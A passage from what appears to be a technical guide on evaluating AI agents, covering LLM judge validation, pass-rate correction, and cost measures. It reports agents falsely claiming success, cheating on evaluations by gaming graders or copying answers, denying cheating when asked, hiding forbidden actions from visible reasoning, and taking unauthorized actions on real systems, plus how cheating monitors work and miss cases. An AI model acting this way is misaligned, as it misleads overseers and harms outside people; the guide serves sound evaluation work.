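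Dubois and colleagues present such practices as considerations rather than universal rules, and much of the evidence for them is anecdotal. They are firmer about changing the scanning model. Another model may apply the same rubric differently, so engineers should validate the whole scanner again. (The section on drift covers judges that change without the operator's knowledge.)

### Comparing the scanner with people

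To validate a scanner, human raters label a sample of traces without seeing the scanner's answers. Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample, with traces from every scanner category, passed and failed runs, and clear and doubtful cases. The sample has to include traces the scanner did not flag, because only these reveal what it misses. The raters should read the traces in random order, without knowing what result the engineers expect.

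One careful person can label a fact, such as whether a refund number is empty. For a matter of judgment, such as whether an email is polite, several people should label the same traces. The engineers should measure how well these raters agree before using the labels, with kappa for two raters or Krippendorff's alpha for more.

Two numbers then describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. Both are easy to miscalculate from a stratified sample. Suppose a judge passes 850 of 1,000 runs and fails 150, and the engineers label 100 runs from each group. They find 91 real successes among the runs it passed and 27 among those it failed. If they pool the 200 labels, the judge appears to recognize 91 of 118 successes (77%) and 73 of 82 failures (89%). But each labeled run from the passed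 group represents 8.5 runs, and each from the failed group only 1.5. With these weights, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 59%, which means the judge passes about two in five of the runs that truly failed.

A scanner with high sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of false successes and wrongly flags 5% of other runs. If 2% of 10,000 live runs are false successes, it will catch 180 of the 200 but also flag 490 other runs, so only 27% of its flags will be correct.

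### Correcting a judged pass rate

Once the engineers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the pass rate it reports. The judge passes most of the true successes and some of the failures:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

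true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 85% of runs, the estimated true success rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or 81.8%. This judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 88.9%, and understates it for a better agent. It also shrinks differences between agents, so if a new version truly succeeds 10 points more often, its judged pass rate rises by only 5.5 points.

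The correction makes the estimate less certain because the error rates are also estimates. Suppose the error rates come from 150 randomly chosen runs, 123 of which people labeled as successes. If runs are independent, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 91%. The 150 human labels alone give an estimate of 82%, with a narrower interval of 76% to 88%. With a judge this weak, the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. The correction becomes useful only when the engineers apply the same error rates to later tests without labeling again.

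A method called PPI++ makes better use of the labels when they come from the agent under test. It starts with the success rate in the labeled runs and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's pass rates on those runs and on all runs. In this example, it would narrow the interval to about 5 points on either side.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the human labels are right and that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, as they do for any judge that beats chance. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new runs as on the labeled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. There, GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The study took the model's error rates from 164 labeled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs.

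A new agent version can easily break this assumption. Suppose the shop's new version writes more confident emails, which lower the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.40. The true success rate falls from 81.8% to 78%, but the judge passes 87.3% of runs. Correcting that pass rate with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of 86%, so the new version appears about four points better than the old one even though it is worse.

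*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Judges graded exam answers in mathematics and biology from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator in the correction. For one judge in biology, this was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, a comparison in biology favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. For the shop, that means labeling some runs of both the old and the new agent.

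No formula can help when a judge or gate never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged none of the 100 conversations, which would happen with either a perfect agent or a useless gate.

### How often agents report success falsely

The kettle run would be a hard case for a judge that relies on what the agent writes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common such false successes are and whether judges detect them. The study covers 9,876 traces from τ2-bench, by agents built on eight model families, and 1,879 traces from AppWorld, which tests coding agents on simulated apps for email, payments and shopping.

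| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| τ2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In τ2-bench, Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" but no phrase such as "I cannot". A person agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels. Advani found 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

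Advani hypothesizes that the telecom figure is low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the state of the service independently. The figure comes from only 15 cases in a single domain.

AppWorld's agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. The result therefore confirms that false success is more than a matter of phrasing. But the 75.8% rate isn't typical, because it excludes runs that ended without a report and two agent designs that never report failure, and it comes from old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

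### Judges against simple classifiers

Advani then compared judges with simple classifiers, which learn from labeled traces the words or app calls that tend to accompany false success. The comparison used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run of the other kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

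| | τ2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier, on new tasks | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Runs that false successes had to be told apart from | Real successes | Failures that the agent admitted |

The AppWorld comparison gave the judges and the classifier different tasks, so it is not evidence against judges. The classifier had learned to predict which failed agents would report success, while the judges were prompted to decide whether the agent had completed its task. Every run had failed, so a judge that correctly answered "no" each time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

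The τ2-bench result is more serious. Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read the traces under five prompts, and none reached 0.65. Three of them also received the full task specification with the expected actions, which should have made the job much easier, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63.

Advani also calculates that a person who reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier ranked the runs, and 13% if the best judge did. This comparison understates the judge's performance, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, but nearly half in the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, 10% of the runs can contain at most about a fifth of them, even with a perfect judge. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes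 are, so the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64 still holds.

The classifiers had the advantage of training on labeled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no training examples. When Advani trained a classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69, only slightly better than the best judge's. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to 0.83.

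In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) also found that a judge did badly on 660 customer-service runs. Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.43. Counting the steps in each run reached 0.72. But such shortcuts don't carry over well to other settings. Longer transcripts indicated failure in airline tasks but very slightly indicated success in retail tasks. A detector that compared each run's text with that of successful runs fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the researchers changed the model that played the customer. If the shop trains a classifier on simulated customers, it should test the classifier again on real ones.

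### What sways a judge

Advani attributes the judges' errors to the confident language agents use when they falsely claim success at the end of a run. One comparison used only failed runs, so a good judge would have given them all a high failure score. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs that claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the last message of runs that admitted failure, so that it claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

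Confident closing words can't be the whole explanation, though. When Advani removed the last message, Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o from 0.49 to 0.52, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. The judges evidently had trouble telling from the tool calls whether the task was done.

Dubois and colleagues list other biases. Judges can rate longer answers higher, as well as answers written by themselves or by similar models. When they compare two traces, the order can affect which one they choose. On a numerical scale, their scores may cluster at a few values. The size of each bias varies with the data, so the engineers should measure it on their own traces. They can swap the order of two traces, or have judges from different model families grade the same runs. They can also repeat Advani's test by taking 30 failed refund runs, changing only the final message to "Your refund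 has been processed", and counting how many verdicts change.

### Newer judges and judges that can look

Advani's five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Nobody has shown whether the leading models of late 2026 would pass Advani's τ2-bench test. Results also depend on how a judge reads the trace. In the Deepchecks study from the section on reading traces by hand, GPT-5.4 located few errors when it read whole traces and far more when it judged one call at a time.

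A judge that sees only the trace also can't check whether the database agrees with what the tools returned, however good the model is. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could look for themselves. They collected 516 labeled traces from web searches, file and database work, and office programs. For everything except the searches, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state so the judge could inspect it with tools.

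| Judge | F1 from the trace alone | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

Tools added about 13 points on average, which brought two cheaper models close to the strongest judge that read only the trace. The benefit depended on the task, with GPT-5 mini gaining 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one type of database. Even the best-scoring judge makes many errors. An F1 score can look high despite them, because a judge that passes every run scores about 67 when half the runs are successes.

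Several systems go further and judge a run by its final state. In *Veritas*, a model writes a grading program for each task, which takes as input the messages and the database from before and after the run. If the agent's messages conflict with the database, the program relies on the database. On τ2-bench, these programs agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79. When the same model wrote grading programs in other coding agents without the *Veritas* instructions, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. One of those programs passed a run that had no identity check because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The test was somewhat artificial because many of the runs were empty or missing their last database change, and real failures may be harder to recognize.

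*Gaia2* (2026) checks each action that changes the environment against a reference solution and uses a model only to judge flexible text, such as the wording of a message. This grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 traces and did better than judges that relied on a model alone. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent, likewise reports fewer wrong labels from a judge for tasks that change an environment's state than from one that scored the agent's steps against a rubric.

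### Rules that a judge can check from the trace

Judges do better when the trace contains all the evidence they need. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has GPT-5 mini check each trace against them. They ran it on 424 τ2-bench traces. People reviewed 13 of the violations it reported for one group of rules and confirmed them all, but with so few checks, the true share of false alarms could still be about 20%.

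AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received full marks for their outcome. Many were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Other violations could matter a great deal to the shop. In seven instances, for example, an agent built on o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity.

AgentPex was much weaker at detecting wrong outcomes. Its score for one group of rules had an AUROC of 0.68, close to that of the best of Advani's judges. Sharma and colleagues explain that some errors in the database can't be seen reliably from the conversation. Their result fits with Advani's. A judge can often detect whether an agent followed a rule that is visible in the trace, but it is a poor substitute for checking the database. The same distinction applies to scanners for cheating, which the next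 section covers.

Checking a trace with AgentPex took about nine model calls and 139 seconds and cost about 2 cents, so the shop could check a full test of 1,000 runs for about $20. It could use such a judge for the wording of emails and for rules that its code can't check. It needs only a short program to find false refunds among live customers. The program would look up every order mentioned in a refund email and report any without a refund in the database, which would have caught the kettle run within minutes.

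Some of the agent's claims, such as "I've asked the courier to collect the kettle", cannot be checked against a record. For these, the shop could train a classifier to choose which traces a person should read. If about 6% of runs were false successes, as in τ2-bench, the engineers would have to check about 1,600 runs to find 100 examples.

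## Handling runs that reach the goal by a forbidden route

In 60 of the shop's 1,000 runs, the agent refunded the right amount for the right order without checking who was asking. The shop's definition counts these runs as failures, but many evaluators would pass them. Evaluators disagree about whether a test should judge only what an agent achieved or also how it got there.

### The case for grading only the result

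Anthropic's engineers advise grading what an agent produced rather than checking that it made particular tool calls in a particular order. They describe the instinct to check the calls as common, but found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. As an example, they cite the airline task that Opus 4.5 failed after it found a loophole in the policy.

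The airline case supports this advice less than it seems to. A grader that compares the final booking with one expected booking would fail such a run on the outcome alone. The solution was better for the customer, but the airline may have to pay for it, so whether the verdict is wrong depends on what the airline wants. Suppose the shop's policy forbids refunds on sale items but allows exchanges, and allows refunds on anything received in an exchange. An agent that suggests an exchange followed by a refund breaks no written rule. The head of customer support has to decide whether this is good service, and close the gap in the policy if it isn't.

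Anthropic doesn't apply its own advice strictly. Its refund agent example requires an identity check, and it also wants graders that an agent can pass only by solving the problem, not by exploiting a loophole. Evaluators therefore have to decide which parts of the route to grade.

### Right results with broken rules

A corrupt success is a run that reaches the right outcome by breaking a required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) searched for such runs in τ-bench, where agents built on three models attempted each airline and retail task four times. GPT-5 judged from the traces whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, made claims that matched its tool calls, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A run that failed on any of these six points no longer counted as a success.

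| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, original success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, violations count as failures | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, original success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, violations count as failures | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes contained at least one violation. Under the stricter rule, Mistral fell from ahead of Kimi to behind it in retail, and the share of retail tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

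Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They read only flagged runs, so their check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped it.

The larger problem with the headline range is that the six points cover much more than forbidden actions. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy account for 50 of the 178 violations, or 28%. More than half were incorrect or unsupported statements about the policy or the customer's data. Some of these were minor, such as saying that a basic economy ticket couldn't be modified without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades, but others could do real damage. In one run, a regular member claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which showed "regular", but still transferred the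 customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The run received full marks because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged, but the colleague might well have paid compensation that wasn't due.

The stricter rule counts both runs equally, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest weighting violations by risk. Their study shows that outcome checks miss many broken rules, but it doesn't show that up to 78% of successes were unacceptable. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses a procedural manual to generate checks of an agent's trace, also found that none of six models reached very high compliance on 285 tasks.

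### When the route should count

One compromise is to grade the route only when violating a restriction on it is harmful in itself. The table applies this compromise to six runs. The flight and certificate examples come from one of Cao and colleagues' Kimi runs, and the others are invented.

| What the agent did on the way to the right outcome | Harm in this run | Should the run fail? |
|---|---|---|
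| Read the order before the policy | None | No |
| Sent a faulty request, which the tool rejected, then corrected it | None | No |
| Told a traveler that an 11 p.m. flight leaves at 5 p.m. | A six-hour wait at the airport | Yes |
| Sent a refund to a gift card after the customer chose a certificate | The customer never agreed to it | Yes |
| Skipped the identity check for a genuine customer | None | Yes |
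| Copied the answer from a file left in the sandbox | None | Yes |

The rule works for the first four runs but would pass the last two. All 60 people in the shop's unchecked runs were genuine customers, so nobody lost money. The check is meant to stop the rare impostor. If 50 impostors a month knew enough to name a real order, and the agent skipped the check 7% of the time, it would pay three or four of them. Engineers should therefore consider what would happen if the agent behaved this way in thousands of live runs, as well as what happened in the test.

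Copying an answer harms no customer, even in thousands of runs, but the resulting pass is not evidence that the agent can do the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, takes this view in the *Background* to its work on cheating. It says the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

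The shop can combine these points in one rule. A run fails because of its route if the same behavior would eventually hurt someone, or if it keeps the pass from measuring the skill under test. The engineers can record other departures from the expected route without changing the verdict.

Such records are useful for diagnosis. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each tool call could run when the agent made it, without requiring any particular sequence. On 200 tasks from the tool-use benchmark BFCL v3, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed an unchecked plan succeeded 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. When a verifier checked the plan first, 94% of runs were free of them. An invalid call that a tool rejects does no harm, so it shouldn't fail the run. But an agent that makes many invalid calls depends on its tools to catch its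 mistakes, and the shop's payment service may not catch them all.

### What trace reviews have found

Cheating means reaching the goal by an action that is out of scope, breaks the rules or exploits a flaw in the test. The word doesn't imply intent. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) divides the cases in CAISI's records into two groups. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer instead of working it out, for example in a published walkthrough or a newer version of the code that contains the fix. In grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic check without doing the work, for example by disabling a test's assertions, writing code that handles only the test's cases, or crashing a server when the task was to exploit a specific flaw.

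Hamin and Edelman found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 0.3% on Cybench, and 0.1% (contamination) and 0.2% (gaming) on SWE-bench Verified. The CVE-Bench figure is so much higher because its grader accepted a crashed server as a success.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own hacking exercises. A language model reviewed each trace for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the cheating rates.

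| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI's rates are much higher than CAISI's, partly because they include failed attempts. People at AISI review the traces behind its published results, and to the best of their knowledge, no reported success came from cheating. METR, by contrast, could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

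It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. CAISI cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that did find the trend. The researchers built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent can pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

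Impossible tasks are an easy way to test for cheating, since any pass proves the agent cheated, but they need a secure sandbox. AISI once accidentally made an exercise impossible by misconfiguring it. The agent wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

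AISI also tested two easier ways to find cheating, one of which was to ask the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they mentioned the action, they often presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

Visible reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for each action how much reasoning to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other traces, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A scanner for cheating therefore has to check the tool calls and their results as well as the agent's account.

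### Forbidden actions outside the test

An agent with internet access can also affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four types of action Claude took on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

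In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

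Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. A list of forbidden actions will probably always have such gaps, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and have the software block everything else. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

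AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the goal was to find a hidden string. The model's usual cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. A grader that checked only whether the agent had found the string would have missed these actions. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

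### How CAISI searches for cheating

CAISI had too many traces for people to read, so it built a review system around language models. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it works:

1. For each benchmark, CAISI writes a rubric with categories for the known ways to cheat and an "other" category. Each category has examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.
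2. The system combines the rubric with the trace, the original grader's score and the intended solution, such as a reference patch or a written walkthrough.
3. Three reviewer models read this material separately. For each category that applies, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. They can also mark that the cheating led directly to the success.
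4. The system averages the confidence scores, and a case counts as detected if the average is 5 or more.

If the reviewers give a case 8, 6 and 2, the average is 5.3 and the case counts. If they give it 9, 3 and 1, the average is 4.3 and the case doesn't count, even though one reviewer was almost certain. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's odd judgments, but the shop may also want a person to read any trace that any reviewer scores 9 or 10.

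CAISI relied on people mostly while it was developing the rubrics. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then read the flagged traces, refine the rubric to remove false alarms, and keep their labels for later validation. Disagreement among the reviewers often means that a rule is unclear.

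The reviewers were considerably more reliable when they had the intended solution, especially on hacking exercises, where task authors hide the target string in many ways. But a reviewer that flags every departure from that solution will also flag the creative solutions that Anthropic wants to protect, including Opus 4.5's loophole. Its flags are therefore useful for choosing which traces to read but not for deciding verdicts.

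### Repairing the test

The best fix is usually to close the loophole, because then nobody has to detect its use. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites, since some searches are legitimate. Evaluators can also restore the test files before grading, add hidden tests with different values, and delete files and version histories that contain the answer. Each restriction makes the test less realistic if it removes something the agent would have in real use.

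Rules in the task description can cover what the software can't block. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench limited agents to the information, files and machines provided. That restriction was too broad, because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up details of the vulnerability. It also states that agents must exploit the specified vulnerability and that causing the required result another way counts as a failure. The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

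The shop has a similar gap in its $100 limit. An agent could split a $140 refund into two payments of $70 and stay within the limit each time. The engineers can have `issue_refund` add up all the refunds for an order, and they can state in the agent's instructions that the limit applies to the total.

Finally, evaluators have to enforce the rules, or agents that ignore them will score higher than those that obey. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them after the test and discarding the runs. If they are common, a model judge can check every run and fail the ones that break a rule. The shop should count even rare violations as failures, because discarding those runs inflates the success rate.

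### When cheating is rare

Automatically failing every run that a scanner flags is risky when few runs involve cheating. Suppose the agent cheats in 1% of the shop's 1,000 runs, and the engineers' scanner has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, like the earlier one for false successes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other runs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
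| All runs | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags about 59 runs, but only 9 of those flags (15%) are right. If the shop failed every flagged run, and the agent had succeeded in 80% of those wrongly flagged, about 40 legitimate successes would count as failures and the success rate would drop by four points. At three minutes a trace, a person can read all 59 in about three hours, so the engineers should use the flags to choose which traces to read. They can reserve automatic failure for checks that almost never raise a false alarm, such as code that detects whether the agent opened the file of expected results.

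The number of flags is also a poor measure of how often the agent cheats. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, an agent that never cheated would raise 60 flags, about as many as the 59 expected here. To tell these cases apart, the engineers would need a very precise estimate of the specificity, and even 1,000 labeled honest runs would leave an uncertainty of about ±1.4 percentage points. Comparing versions is also hard, because if a new version cheated twice as often, the expected number of flags would rise only from 59 to 67, a difference that could be due to chance.

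A second scanner can reduce the number of runs to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, both scanners would flag about 11 runs, and 8 of those would be real cases. But language models that work from the same rubric tend to misread the same traces, so the engineers should measure the error rates of the two scanners combined.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for a much rarer event, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The first stage filtered about 481 million traces for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others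 of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging but limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four.

Anthropic's earlier search of roughly 141,000 traces had found only three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it had left out a set of traces from runs that also had internet access. Measuring the scanner's accuracy would not have revealed this, since the scanner never received those traces. Before the shop's engineers rely on a scan, they should compare the number of traces it read with the number of runs the harness started.

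## Computing cost and reliability from the verdicts

Once every run has a verdict, the engineers can calculate the agent's cost and reliability. Both depend on the success rate, which ranged from 76% to 85.4% in the shop's test under different verdict rules.

### Three measures of cost

The cost per run, c, is what one attempt costs in model and tool fees. Dividing it by the success rate p gives the cost per success, c / p. Neither measure includes the cost of putting a failure right, which the full cost per task adds:

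full cost per task = c + (1 − p)h

Here h is the average cost of repairing a failure. Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, and each failure costs $6 in staff time.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Cost per success | $0.63 | $0.29 |
| Full cost per task | $0.50 + 0.20 × $6 = $1.70 | $0.20 + 0.30 × $6 = $2.00 |

Y costs less than half as much as X per run and per success, but X is cheaper once repairs are included. X costs 30 cents more per run and fails on one fewer task in every ten, so it is the better choice whenever a repair costs more than $3. The shop doesn't need a precise estimate of the repair cost h if it is clearly above or below $3.

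Retries can reverse the ranking again. Suppose a database check catches every failure and the harness then retries the task once. If the two attempts are independent, Y fails both in 9% of tasks, and its full cost drops to $0.20 + 0.30 × $0.20 + 0.09 × $6 = $0.80, while X's drops to $0.84. But if Y always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, retrying never helps, and Y's full cost rises to $2.06. The engineers can tell these cases apart only by running each task several times. They should also check whether failed attempts have effects that a retry can't undo, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer.

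### Costs that are easy to leave out

The simple formula assumes that checking is free and that the shop notices every failure. A fuller version is

full cost per task = c + r + (1 − p)(d × h + (1 − d) × u)

where r is the cost of checking a run, d is the share of failures the shop catches, and u is the cost of a failure it misses. Suppose a judge costs 2 cents a run and a person reads one trace in 20 at $1.50 each, which makes r 9.5 cents. The shop catches 90% of failures, and a missed one costs $40 because the customer disputes the payment or stops buying. The average failure then costs $9.40 instead of $6. X costs about $2.48 per task and Y about $3.12, so X's advantage has doubled.

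The missed failures are a tenth of the total but make up over 40% of what failures cost. An operator who records repair costs only for the failures that staff worked on will leave out the cost of false successes like the kettle run.

### Medians and rare large costs

Suppose the shop had no spending limit, and 95 of every 100 runs cost $0.10 while the other five got stuck in a loop and cost $3 each. The mean is 24.5 cents and the median is 10 cents. The engineers can use the mean to predict the bill and the median to describe a typical run, but they need a high percentile or a list of the most expensive runs to see that five runs account for 61% of the spending. They need the same for waiting times, because the median can be eight seconds even when some customers wait three minutes.

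Repair costs can be even more uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. If one failure in 1,000 costs the shop $5,000, it adds $5 to h, nearly doubling the $6 estimate. The shop's test contained 200 failures under the stricter verdict rule, so it had only an 18% chance of including one of these. The engineers will have to estimate such costs from past incidents and from the worst damage the agent could do with its tools.

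### What agents cost on public benchmarks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the largest public comparison of agents' cost and accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or roughly $1.84 a run, to test nine models on nine benchmarks. They ran the models in different harnesses and recorded the token count and dollar cost for each.

They then drew a Pareto frontier for each benchmark, which connects the agents with the best accuracy at each budget. An agent falls below the frontier if another agent, or a random mixture of two others, is at least as accurate for the same money. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on it for seven. The frontier counts only the cost of running the agent, so Gemini 2.0 Flash may not be the best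 choice for the shop. A very cheap agent with low accuracy can be on the frontier and still be expensive once somebody has to repair its failures.

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of them. In the abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Since most agents ran only once per benchmark, some of the differences are probably due to chance.

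Kapoor and colleagues have since extended the leaderboard to 26,597 runs, then paused adding new models so they could work on reliability. The newest model among its top agents is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which model to buy now. But it is good evidence of how much the price of similar results can vary. The dollar figures here are for one pass through the whole benchmark.

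| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | o4-mini High: 56.0%, $11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56.0%, $42 |
| SciCode | o4-mini Low: 9.2%, $2 | o3 Medium: 9.2%, $111 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 Medium: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0%, $1,577 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5: 77.8%, $87 | Claude Opus 4.1: 51.1%, $412 |

Both the model and the harness differ in all four pairs, so the table can't show which of them saved the money. Both affect the number of steps, and extra steps are expensive because a harness usually resends the whole conversation with each model call. In *UniACE*, Zhu and colleagues ran models in one shared harness. Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within two points of each other on a web-shopping test, but Llama took five times as many steps and read more than 15 times as many input tokens.

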